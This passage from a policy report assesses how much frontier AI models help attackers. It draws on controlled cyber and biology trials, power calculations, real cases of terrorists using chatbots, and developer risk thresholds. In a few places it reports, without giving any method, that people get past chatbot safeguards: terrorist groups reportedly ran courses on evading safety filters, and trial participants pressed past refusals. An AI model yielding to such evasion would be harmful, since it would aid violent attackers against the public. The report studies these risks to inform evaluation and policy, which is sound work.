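*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports another RAND trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants actually carried out their tasks. This is possible with cyber attacks because they can be run on a practice network without harming anyone. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools. Most differences between the two groups in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone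 completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical training.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue. If so, a model could increase both the number of people who persist with an attack and their chance of success. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, but this result was not significant either. AI may also have affected who finished, so the two groups may differ in other ways despite randomisation.

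Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help people got from products with safeguards, which may be less than the models could have given without them.

### The laboratory trial

The most thorough test of whether models help novices do physical work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience each worked alone in a biology laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from three developers, without the filters that normally block dangerous subjects. The other 76 had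 only the internet.

Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers then blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, for the control group. Only four people in that group reported occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, so the assessors could not tell who had used a model.

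Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the model group completed the step in 21 of them.

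Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that the true ratio is above 1. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But together with the results on intermediate steps, it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

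### Why good advice may not lead to success

Models already did very well on written biology tests when the trial began, but they helped little in the laboratory. This seems to be partly because some skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong materials. Participants with a model asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Participants who used a model more were no more likely to succeed in growing cells. During the trial, people who had the models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

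The results are quite different on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. The two trials used different tasks and people, so comparing them doesn't cleanly separate the effect of advice from the difficulty of execution, but the difference is what we would expect if the hands-on part were the obstacle.

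Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree that unwritten know-how is such a barrier. They point to a lone attacker who succeeded at complex technical work, and argue that models can put the key elements of such work into words. They tested this in conversations with three models from 2024, whose answers they judged accurate. The attacker's case shows that some determined people can learn difficult skills without a mentor. However, no novices acted on the models' advice in these tests, and Hong and colleagues found that much of the benefit disappeared when novices tried to do so.

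A real improvement at one step can also be hard to see in the final result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 30% and 20% for the people who reach them. Then 3% finish the job. If a model raises the first rate to 90% and leaves the others unchanged, 5.4% finish. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about two people would finish without the model and four with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

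An attack on a physical asset also depends on both planning and execution. A model may help greatly with the written plan but not at all with staying calm at a fence, and an attacker who fails there gains nothing from the better plan. A trial that tests only planning can therefore overestimate a model's effect on real attacks. It could also underestimate the effect if attackers consulted a model again whenever something went wrong, as the laboratory participants could.

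### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. If p₁ is the success rate with the internet only and p₂ the rate with the model as well, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

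The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n = 7.84 × 25 = 196, or about 200 people in each group and 400 in all.

| Internet only | With the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
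| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | about 3,900 |

Studying rare successes therefore takes very large trials, even when the model doubles or triples how often they occur. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 200 to about 330.

If a model truly doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, but the trial has only 20 people in each group, researchers using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would find a significant difference only about 7% of the time. Otherwise, they would report "no significant uplift". For someone who initially thought this effect and no effect were equally likely, that null result would lower the probability of the effect only from 50% to about 48%. With 200 people in each group, a null result would lower it to about 17%.

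Even a fairly large trial can be too small to reliably detect an effect if the task turns out harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group would have been plenty. But only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a success rate of roughly 12%. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

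A developer who wants to use a trial as evidence of safety should decide beforehand how much uplift would be unacceptable, then check whether the trial's uncertainty interval rules it out. The laboratory trial estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, and its interval probably rules out a gain of more than 2.6-fold for the models and novices tested. This upper limit is more informative than "not significant", but whether a gain of up to 2.6-fold is tolerable depends on the harm in question.

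### A safe trial for physical security

There appears to be no public controlled trial of uplift for conventional attacks or for defeating physical security. Participants in such a trial could act as defenders of a fictional site, finding weaknesses in its protection and recommending improvements within a fixed budget, so nobody would need to plan an attack.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* advises researchers to start from an explicit threat model and take several measurements during the trial. For attacks on physical assets, the threat might be an untrained person working alone, so researchers would screen out people with relevant experience. They would give about 200 participants access to the internet alone and another 200 access to the internet and one fixed version of a model, with the same number of hours for each group. A pilot would show whether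 the task was too hard or too easy for the groups to differ much.

The site's designers would choose detection and delay values, calculate P_E for every route, and plant a known set of flaws. Participants could be scored on whether they identify the weakest route and how much their recommended changes would raise its P_E. The researchers should also count reported flaws that don't exist, since a model can make people confident in wrong answers. A few contradictions between the site's documents would test whether people check what the model tells them. Security professionals who don't know which group each participant was in would grade the reasoning.

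Nobody can look up a fictional site, so the trial would miss the help a model gives with searching. The researchers could partly make up for this with a closed collection of invented maps, records and web pages, most of them irrelevant.

Some restrictions would keep the results from helping an attacker. The site should not resemble a real one, and its figures should not come from real equipment. Participants would work on isolated computers and take nothing away, and the researchers would publish each group's scores but no answers, conversations or prompts. Hong and colleagues needed approval to publish from an advisory board that included security experts and weighed the risks of publication. A trial of physical security could use a similar board.

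Researchers could reuse the same site to test new models, as long as its details stay secret. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions standard task libraries among the solutions that researchers are developing. Repeating one task would let researchers see whether uplift grows from one generation of models to the next. The existing trials can't show this because each used a different task.

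Because a defender has to find every serious weakness in a site while an intruder needs only one, the researchers should record whether each participant found any serious weakness as well as how many. They could also let people stop early without losing pay, since a trial that paid people only for staying to the end would miss the motivational effect that Aguirre and colleagues suspect. If more of the internet group gave up, that would be some evidence of the effect.

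## What real attacks show

Participants in controlled trials don't intend to hurt anyone, so researchers can only guess how far the results apply to people who do. Records of real attacks cover people who meant to cause harm and feared arrest. But each attack happens only once, so researchers can't see how the same person would have done without a model.

### What a single case can establish

Police who search a suspect's phone or get records from a developer may learn when the suspect consulted a chatbot and about what, which is often enough to tell which stage of the attack the questions concerned. Sometimes the public learns much less. In August 2026 Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The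 Hague, quotes the police allegation that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". Readers cannot tell from this what the teenager asked or whether the answers were useful.

Showing that an attacker relied on a chatbot's answer is harder. A correct detail in a plan could have come from many sources. An unusual mistake can be better evidence, because if it appears in both the chat log and the attack, the attacker probably got it from the chatbot.

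Even then, the record rarely shows that the attack would have failed without the model, or that it wouldn't have happened. A list of cases doesn't solve this, however long it is. Let p₁ be the success rate of attackers who use a model, and p₀ the rate the same attackers would have had without it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, the share of successful attacks that depended on the model is

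F = 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

Suppose 300 attackers use a model and 30 of them succeed, so p₁ is 10%. If 10% would have succeeded without it, F is zero and the model made no difference to any of the 30. If only 5% would have, F is one half, and 15 of the attacks succeeded because of the model. A list of the 30 successful attacks would be the same in both cases. The list also omits the 270 failures, so a reader can't calculate p₁ from it.

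Few people would doubt that a model had helped an attacker if a log showed that the attacker had been stuck on one step for months, asked the model about it, and got past it the next day by following the answer.

### Two lists of cases

Two organisations have counted cases, with quite different results:

| | ICCT | Tech Against Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 plots involving 15 people | More than 30 |
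| Date | Data to September 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| Area | Europe and North America | Worldwide |
| Role of AI | A chatbot supported a violent plot | AI acted as an "operational assistant" |

Much of the gap comes from geography. For example, Tech Against Terrorism includes the November 2025 car bombing in Delhi, which killed at least a dozen people, but Delhi is outside the area that ICCT covers. Both organisations are interested in operational use, so someone who used AI only to make propaganda should not appear on either list.

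That line can be hard to draw. A 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that he wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, which sounds like propaganda. According to HeadTopics, the Southport Inquiry heard an allegation that ChatGPT had also given him a map of the school, which would be help with reconnaissance. So whether compilers should put this case on a list depends on which parts of the chat history they know about.

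Both lists also depend on what police, courts and journalists make public, so neither count is an estimate of how many attackers have used AI. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention body, describes Tech Against Terrorism's list as a tracker of "public cases".

Tech Against Terrorism puts the combined death toll of its cases at more than 70. The figure counts everyone who died in attacks where the attacker had used AI. If a chatbot contributed a minor detail to an attack that killed ten people, all ten deaths are included. News reports have nonetheless treated the figure as a count of deaths that AI caused. HeadTopics, for example, writes that AI systems directly assisted extremists in planning attacks, "resulting in more than 70 deaths".

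A few attacks probably account for most of the toll. The Delhi bombing makes up roughly a sixth of it, while nobody died in the Finnish stabbing. The total could change a good deal if the compilers reconsidered one or two cases.

The Delhi case also shows how hard it is to tell how much a language model contributed. The National quotes Tech Against Terrorism's description of a group linked to al-Qaeda whose "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube for technical research. Because the group already had a specialist, the right baseline is what an engineer could do with YouTube and a search engine. The description doesn't show that ChatGPT helped the engineer more than YouTube did.

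### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself just before the explosion. Police later said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. He asked it about explosives, ammunition and whether certain goods were legal. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

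OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already publicly available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. This doesn't contradict the sheriff, who was describing the man's use of ChatGPT and not whether he could have found the same facts elsewhere. Like other appeals to public information, OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether ChatGPT saved him time or helped him put the facts together. His questions suggest that ChatGPT didn't make much difference, though. Most were requests for single facts, which search engines are also good at finding, and he had years of military training.

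Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was barely damaged. The limited harm is weak evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's answers. The answers may have been poor, the attacker may have ignored them, or he may not have intended to do more damage. Investigators would have to trace each decision about the device to its source to know which explanation is right.

Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* describes the case as significant because AI assisted extremist activity that crossed "into the physical realm". The case does show that AI assisted a physical act, but it is less clear that the act was extremist. The FBI described the explosion as an apparent suicide by a troubled veteran, so a list of cases that required a terrorist motive might leave it out. The examples given to the Southport Inquiry included it.

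### The Palm Springs bombing

In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The explosion did far more damage than the one in Las Vegas. Federal investigators said records from an AI chat application showed the bomber had used it to research explosives.

Prosecutors also charged a second man with supplying materials for the bomb. If the charge was right, the attacker got his information partly from a chatbot but needed another person for the materials. This is what we would expect if written advice helps least with acquiring materials. An attack can still depend on both the supplier and the chatbot, since an attacker may fail for lack of either materials or knowledge.

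### Organised use by Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence of AI use by an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two main factions, in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July 2026). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, who described both factions using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews of past missions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* notes that before the study came out, most documented use by terrorists had been for propaganda and recruitment.

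The former members described organised use of AI. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the groups had institutionalised AI use through "specialized units and internal training". The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State had offered courses in writing prompts and getting past safety filters since 2023, and had trained Boko Haram commanders.

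If so, trials with inexperienced users may underestimate how much a model can help such groups, because Boko Haram's factions seem to have organised the practice that those users lack.

Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* summarises a New York Times report in which former commanders described a failed assault on a military base. A physical barrier had stopped the attackers, and afterwards the group consulted AI tools for ideas.

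In this case the attackers didn't need a model for reconnaissance, since they had already run into the barrier. A user who can describe the place himself also avoids many of the local errors that GAO found. A model may therefore be more useful to a group returning after a failure than to a stranger planning a first attempt, and a barrier that worked once may delay the next assault for less time.

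Still, the group's request for ideas doesn't show that it got a good one, and an experienced fighter might have suggested the same thing as the model. The episode would be strong evidence of uplift if the group had run out of its own ideas, followed the model's advice and then got through.

### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich had unusually good access. She had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust building. She did about two interviews per person, so she could return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. She also had accounts from two rival factions, which is better than having them from one because rivals have less opportunity to agree on a story.

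But all of this evidence is self-reported. A former fighter may exaggerate the group's sophistication to seem important, or play down his own part by crediting a chatbot. He may also misremember which chatbot he used, or repeat a story he heard from others. Ten accounts may describe the same incident and all come from one witness. The 27 people interviewed had left the movement and agreed to talk, so they aren't a random sample of its members, and the interviews can't show what share of fighters or attacks involved AI.

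Even the dates of the interviews are uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says they took place in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, whereas Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because a fighter who was impressed by a chatbot in 2023 was using a much weaker model than one who was impressed in 2026, and probably got past weaker safeguards too.

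A former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." This is a plausible reason for people who handle explosives to value advice. But interviews leave out anyone who died after following a wrong answer, and the survivors may remember the models as more accurate than they were.

Readers of Juelich's study have sometimes claimed more than she does. ICCT says her research demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails", but ADF Magazine quotes her as saying that users had got around "some safeguards".

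*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is more sceptical. It accepts that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds limited evidence that they significantly enhance operational capability. Juelich's interviews are much better evidence that groups use AI than that it improves their results, so they don't refute this finding. But they make it harder to dismiss AI as a novelty for such groups, because training people and running special units takes effort that commanders presumably thought was worthwhile.

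Commanders can be wrong about how much AI helped them, just as participants in the laboratory trial overestimated how much the models would help. A better check would compare the attacks of units that adopted AI early with those of units that adopted it late, before and after each unit adopted it. Developers could also search their logs for conversations that match the accounts in the interviews. Neither check would be easy, because the factions acquired other technology in the same years and their enemies changed tactics.

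### Cases that nobody sees

Public lists mostly include cases that ended in an attack or an arrest. People who considered an attack and gave up rarely appear. Some may have given up because a chatbot refused to help or its answer made the attack look too difficult. Others may have wasted months on bad advice. Researchers would rarely hear of these cases, which would count against the idea that models help attackers.

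Other omissions have the opposite effect because they hide attackers' use of AI. An attacker may delete his chats or use a model that runs on his own computer. The Counter Extremism Project notes that police cannot monitor ChatGPT in real time and do not have unrestricted access to what its users ask. Some attacks that appear to have involved no AI may therefore have involved a lot of it. There is no obvious way to tell which kind of omission is larger.

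The number of known cases is rising. Eleven of the twelve plots that ICCT examined date from 2025 or later, and DW reports that the research group Militant Wire found a notable rise in AI-assisted incidents in 2025. GNET describes a growing list of confirmed cases that year, including those in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, whereas an earlier British case had seemed unique.

But more people in general now use chatbots. If there were 200 plots every year and the share of plotters who used a chatbot rose from 5% to 50%, just as it might among everyone else, the number of plots involving AI would rise from 10 to 100 with no increase in total plots or successful attacks. Investigators have also learned to look for chat logs, so they probably find AI use that they would have missed a few years ago.

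To tell whether AI affects attacks or attackers use it only because it is popular, researchers would need to know whether attackers use chatbots more than similar people who don't attack, and whether attacks have become more frequent or succeed more often. Even an increase in attacks could have other causes. More cases in which someone used a chatbot would do little to answer the question.

Rueben Dass, the terrorism researcher in Singapore, points out that lone attackers used to get help from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted them through social media. Someone who asks a chatbot today might have found such a planner ten years ago. An experienced planner may know more about attacks than a chatbot does, so an attacker who uses a chatbot instead could end up with only slightly more information, or even less. But a chatbot is easier to find, and talking to it doesn't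 create a link to a known terrorist that an intelligence agency might notice.

### OpenAI's referrals to the police

Developers can see some attack planning that public lists miss. According to HeadTopics, Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the Southport Inquiry that the company had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 over credible and imminent attack planning. By comparison, ICCT found twelve plots over a much longer period.

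The comparison suggests that the lists include only a small part of the worrying conversations people have with chatbots, but it doesn't show that they miss hundreds of terrorist plots. A referral is a suspicion based on what someone typed, and some of the people referred may have been fantasising, or threatening a relative rather than planning an extremist attack. The number of referrals that led police to weapons or an actual plan would be more useful.

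The number of referrals also depends on where OpenAI sets its threshold. Real attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter would mostly flag other people. If 100 out of 100 million users were planning an attack, a filter might catch 90 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be planning an attack. A company that lowered its threshold would report many more people, even if no more of them were dangerous, so a rise in referrals from one quarter to the next could reflect a change in policy.

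The inquiry also heard about a case that fell below the threshold. OpenAI suspended a user's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly asked about gun violence, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In early 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fishman said the company's referral process had improved since then.

Whether the decision was a mistake, as it appears in hindsight, depends on how many other users asked similar questions and never hurt anyone. A referral may not have stopped her, since the attack came more than six months after the suspension. The suspension also had a drawback, because OpenAI cannot review the later conversations of a user who moves to another company's chatbot.

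Fishman told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was not surprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. Its popularity is a fair reason not to conclude that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its rivals just because attackers mention it more often. But it is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers were harmless, which can only be judged from the conversations.

Referrals to police may also bias future lists of cases toward plots that involved AI. If OpenAI reports a user and police then arrest him, his plot becomes public partly because he used ChatGPT, while a similar plot by someone who used only books may go unnoticed. Any such bias will grow as developers get better at spotting attackers.

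## From test results to judgements of risk and to rules

Records of attacks show that some attackers use chatbots, and tests show what information chatbots will give them. Governments and developers have to use this evidence to judge how much the danger has grown and decide what to do about it. A test score alone can't settle either question, because it doesn't show who would use the model or how much damage they would do.

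### Why a score is not a risk estimate

Lukošiūtė and Swanda make this argument about cyber attacks. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences would be. A capability evaluation identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But the frequency also depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool. They have more reason to if it cuts their costs, lets them run many attacks at once, needs little skill, or helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on which attackers adopt it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't have attacked before.

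Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this to their own test of 100 technical questions. The three models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered at least 90% of the questions, with accuracy between 33% and 55%. Despite these scores, they judged the risk only moderate, because the models sped up known techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge but didn't let anyone attack on a much larger scale.

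Security researchers have misjudged before which techniques attackers would adopt. A 2013 paper on fooling image-recognition software with tiny, calculated changes to a picture has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a lack of documented cases in which attackers used this method to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

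They also discuss the opposing view that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Later events partly support the objection. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. A judgement of "moderate risk" based on much older models is therefore no guide to current ones, although the reasoning behind it still applies.

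Much of that reasoning also applies to physical attacks, but the factors have different weights. Running attacks in parallel matters less, because each attack on a physical asset needs somebody, or at least some equipment, at the site. Lower labour costs also matter less, since many attackers aren't trying to make a profit. Ease of use probably matters more, because someone with no experience of planning can ask a chatbot for a plan, and even a bad plan might persuade them to try. Physical attacks can also do irreversible harm, such as killing people, whereas a company can often restore lost data from a backup.

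### The risk equation with numbers

The risk equation from the start of the report, R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C, shows how these factors combine. Take an invented site where P_A, the likelihood of an attempt, is 0.02 a year, the protection works 90% of the time, and a successful attack would cost $100 million. The expected loss is

R = 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) × $100 million = $0.2 million a year

| Change | P_A | P_E | Expected loss a year |
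|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.9 | $0.2 million |
| Attempts double | 0.04 | 0.9 | $0.4 million |
| Protection gets worse | 0.02 | 0.8 | $0.4 million |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.8 | $0.8 million |

A fall in P_E from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the share of attempts that succeed, from 10% to 20%. A model that encouraged twice as many people to try, without improving their chances of success, would add just as much to the expected loss.

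We can also work out how much a measured uplift adds to the risk. If a is the share of attackers who would use the model, U is their uplift, and the number of attempts stays the same, the added loss is

ΔR = P_A × a × U × C

If the uplift is 10 percentage points and every attacker uses the model, the increase is $0.2 million, as before. If only 30% of attackers use it, the increase is $60,000. A trial can estimate U, but a has to be estimated from another source.

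U in this formula is the increase in the rate of successful attacks, but the attack-planning trials measured the quality of plans. Suppose a model raises the share of viable plans from 20% to 24%, and half of viable plans succeed at this site. The success rate then rises from 10% to 12%, so U is 2 percentage points. Using the 4-point gain in viability as U would double the estimated effect.

Each kind of evaluation therefore supplies only part of the estimate:

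| Evaluation | What it informs |
|---|---|
| Refusal test | How easily users get an answer, which limits any effect on P_A or P_E |
| Covert investigation | Whether a persistent user can get viable help from a real product |
| Reconnaissance study | Part of 1 − P_E, through the attacker's knowledge of the site |
| Controlled trial | The change in 1 − P_E, if better plans lead to more successes |
| Records of real attacks | P_A, the share of attackers who use a model, and sometimes C |
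| Evaluation of the site itself | P_E and C before any effect from a model |

None of the model evaluations provides much evidence about changes in C. A model could raise C by leading an attacker to choose a more damaging target. Evaluators could study this by asking experts to rate each plan's likely consequences separately from its viability.

### What US agencies measured

An October 2023 executive order required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks AI poses to their sectors. In December 2024 GAO reviewed the first 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, and found that none measured both how likely a harmful event was and how much damage it would do. Agencies need both measurements to calculate R, or even to rank the risks properly.

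Sixteen of the government's 17 AI risk assessments covered potential risks, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, but seven of the 17 only partly connected their proposed remedies to particular risks, and the other ten didn't connect them at all. An agency that hasn't estimated its risks has no good way to decide which remedy to pay for first.

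The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and GAO put much of the blame on incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. The department had issued a better template in August 2024, but the new version still didn't fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. GAO recommended a quick update, and the department agreed.

The recommendation was still open in February 2026. The department said the government had paused its main infrastructure security policy for a review following a March 2025 executive order. It expected to finish the update by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked it to act quickly.

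The agencies have a reasonable excuse for leaving out likelihood, since Wyss and others doubt that anyone can estimate it well for deliberate attacks. But the agencies could still have given a range. If P_A at the invented site is between 0.005 and 0.08, the expected loss is between $50,000 and $800,000 a year. That range is wide, but even at its upper end a $5 million annual guard contract would be poor value there.

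### Which harms have thresholds

Developers have their own way of turning test results into decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. A common element of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the developer would need new protections.

The three largest American developers choose slightly different harms:

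| Developer | Harms with capability thresholds | Conventional physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves itself | No threshold of their own |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | No threshold of their own |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI | No threshold of their own |

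Developers usually take on obligations when a model reaches a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises certain protections once a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this promise holds regardless of what competitors do, while some of the policy's other measures are only recommendations for the whole industry.

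Developers restrict help with conventional attacks on buildings through a usage policy that forbids customers to use the product for violence, and by training the model to refuse. A developer may enforce both restrictions strictly, but no threshold obliges it to measure, before releasing a new model, how much the model would help with such an attack.

The reason is fairly clear from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $100 million attack in the worked example would cause less than a thousandth of that damage. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Most conventional attacks would not be severe enough, and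 they would not be new, because people carried them out long before chatbots existed.

There is a good case for this narrow list. Careful evaluations are expensive, and a developer that has to test for every risk may do none of the tests well. Anthropic (2026) says that AI risk governance should be proportional, and a biological attack could do far more damage than an attack on a single building. A threshold for conventional attacks would also be hard to define, because the baseline is high and much of the relevant knowledge is dual use.

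The case for including conventional attacks is that they are much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths a year. Twenty conventional attacks a year that kill an average of three people each would cause 60. If a model made both kinds 10% more frequent, it would add one expected death a year from biological attacks and six from conventional ones. This comparison depends heavily on the probability of the biological attack, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten, and a society may reasonably worry more about a catastrophe than the expected deaths suggest. Still, a list based only on the worst outcome will leave out some of the most likely ones.

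Planning skills are also useful for several kinds of attack. RAND's biological trial scored the operational side of plans separately, and an evaluator could use much the same tasks to study a conventional attack. Covering conventional attacks may therefore take less work than designing new tests from scratch.

OpenAI's framework contains a possible compromise. It has a second list, called Research Categories, for harms that might become severe but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria. The company develops threat models and evaluations for these without attaching the full obligations of a threshold. Nuclear and radiological risks are on this list, while Google DeepMind gives them a threshold. Conventional attacks on infrastructure could be added to the list too. That seems the best arrangement for now. Nobody has measured the uplift for these attacks, so it would be odd to block a model's release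 over it, but it should still be measured.

Persuasion is a less encouraging precedent, because OpenAI moved it out of the framework altogether and relies on product rules and misuse investigations, much as it does for conventional violence. Some of these rules are in the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a recent revision kept the absolute prohibitions but put less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining the purpose of the highest-ranking rules. This may not change what the models refuse, but readers can't check that from the document as they could from a published test.

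These arrangements may change soon. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework in response to a cyber incident unrelated to physical attacks. Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

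### Mandatory testing and the Senate hearings

Senator Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She has said that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. She wants stronger safeguards before models are released, regular updates to them, and reports to the police about illegal activity, according to IBTimes UK. Homeland Security Newswire reports that she may also seek mandatory testing before release.

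Developers already have some legal duties. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A federal testing requirement could go further by letting an outside body choose the test, whereas companies now pick their own prompts and grading rules. It would also produce results before a model's public release rather than six months afterwards.

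A law could set a minimum refusal rate, which would be easy to enforce but also easy to game, because a developer could train its model on similar prompts or make it refuse harmless questions too. Requiring a controlled trial for each release would produce better evidence, but a trial with hundreds of participants takes months, and developers update their models more often than that. A sensible law might require quick tests for every major release and an occasional trial to check whether the quick tests predict its results. Legislators would also have to decide what happens after a bad result, which is harder to agree on than the testing.

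In March 2026 August Pfluger, who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, wrote to GAO asking how AI had changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities, and how federal agencies work with technology companies to stop them (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). He was in effect asking for evidence about uplift, which GAO's covert test was not designed to provide. The Senate hearings would be more useful if they started from that question rather than from the four plans.

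### Account monitoring

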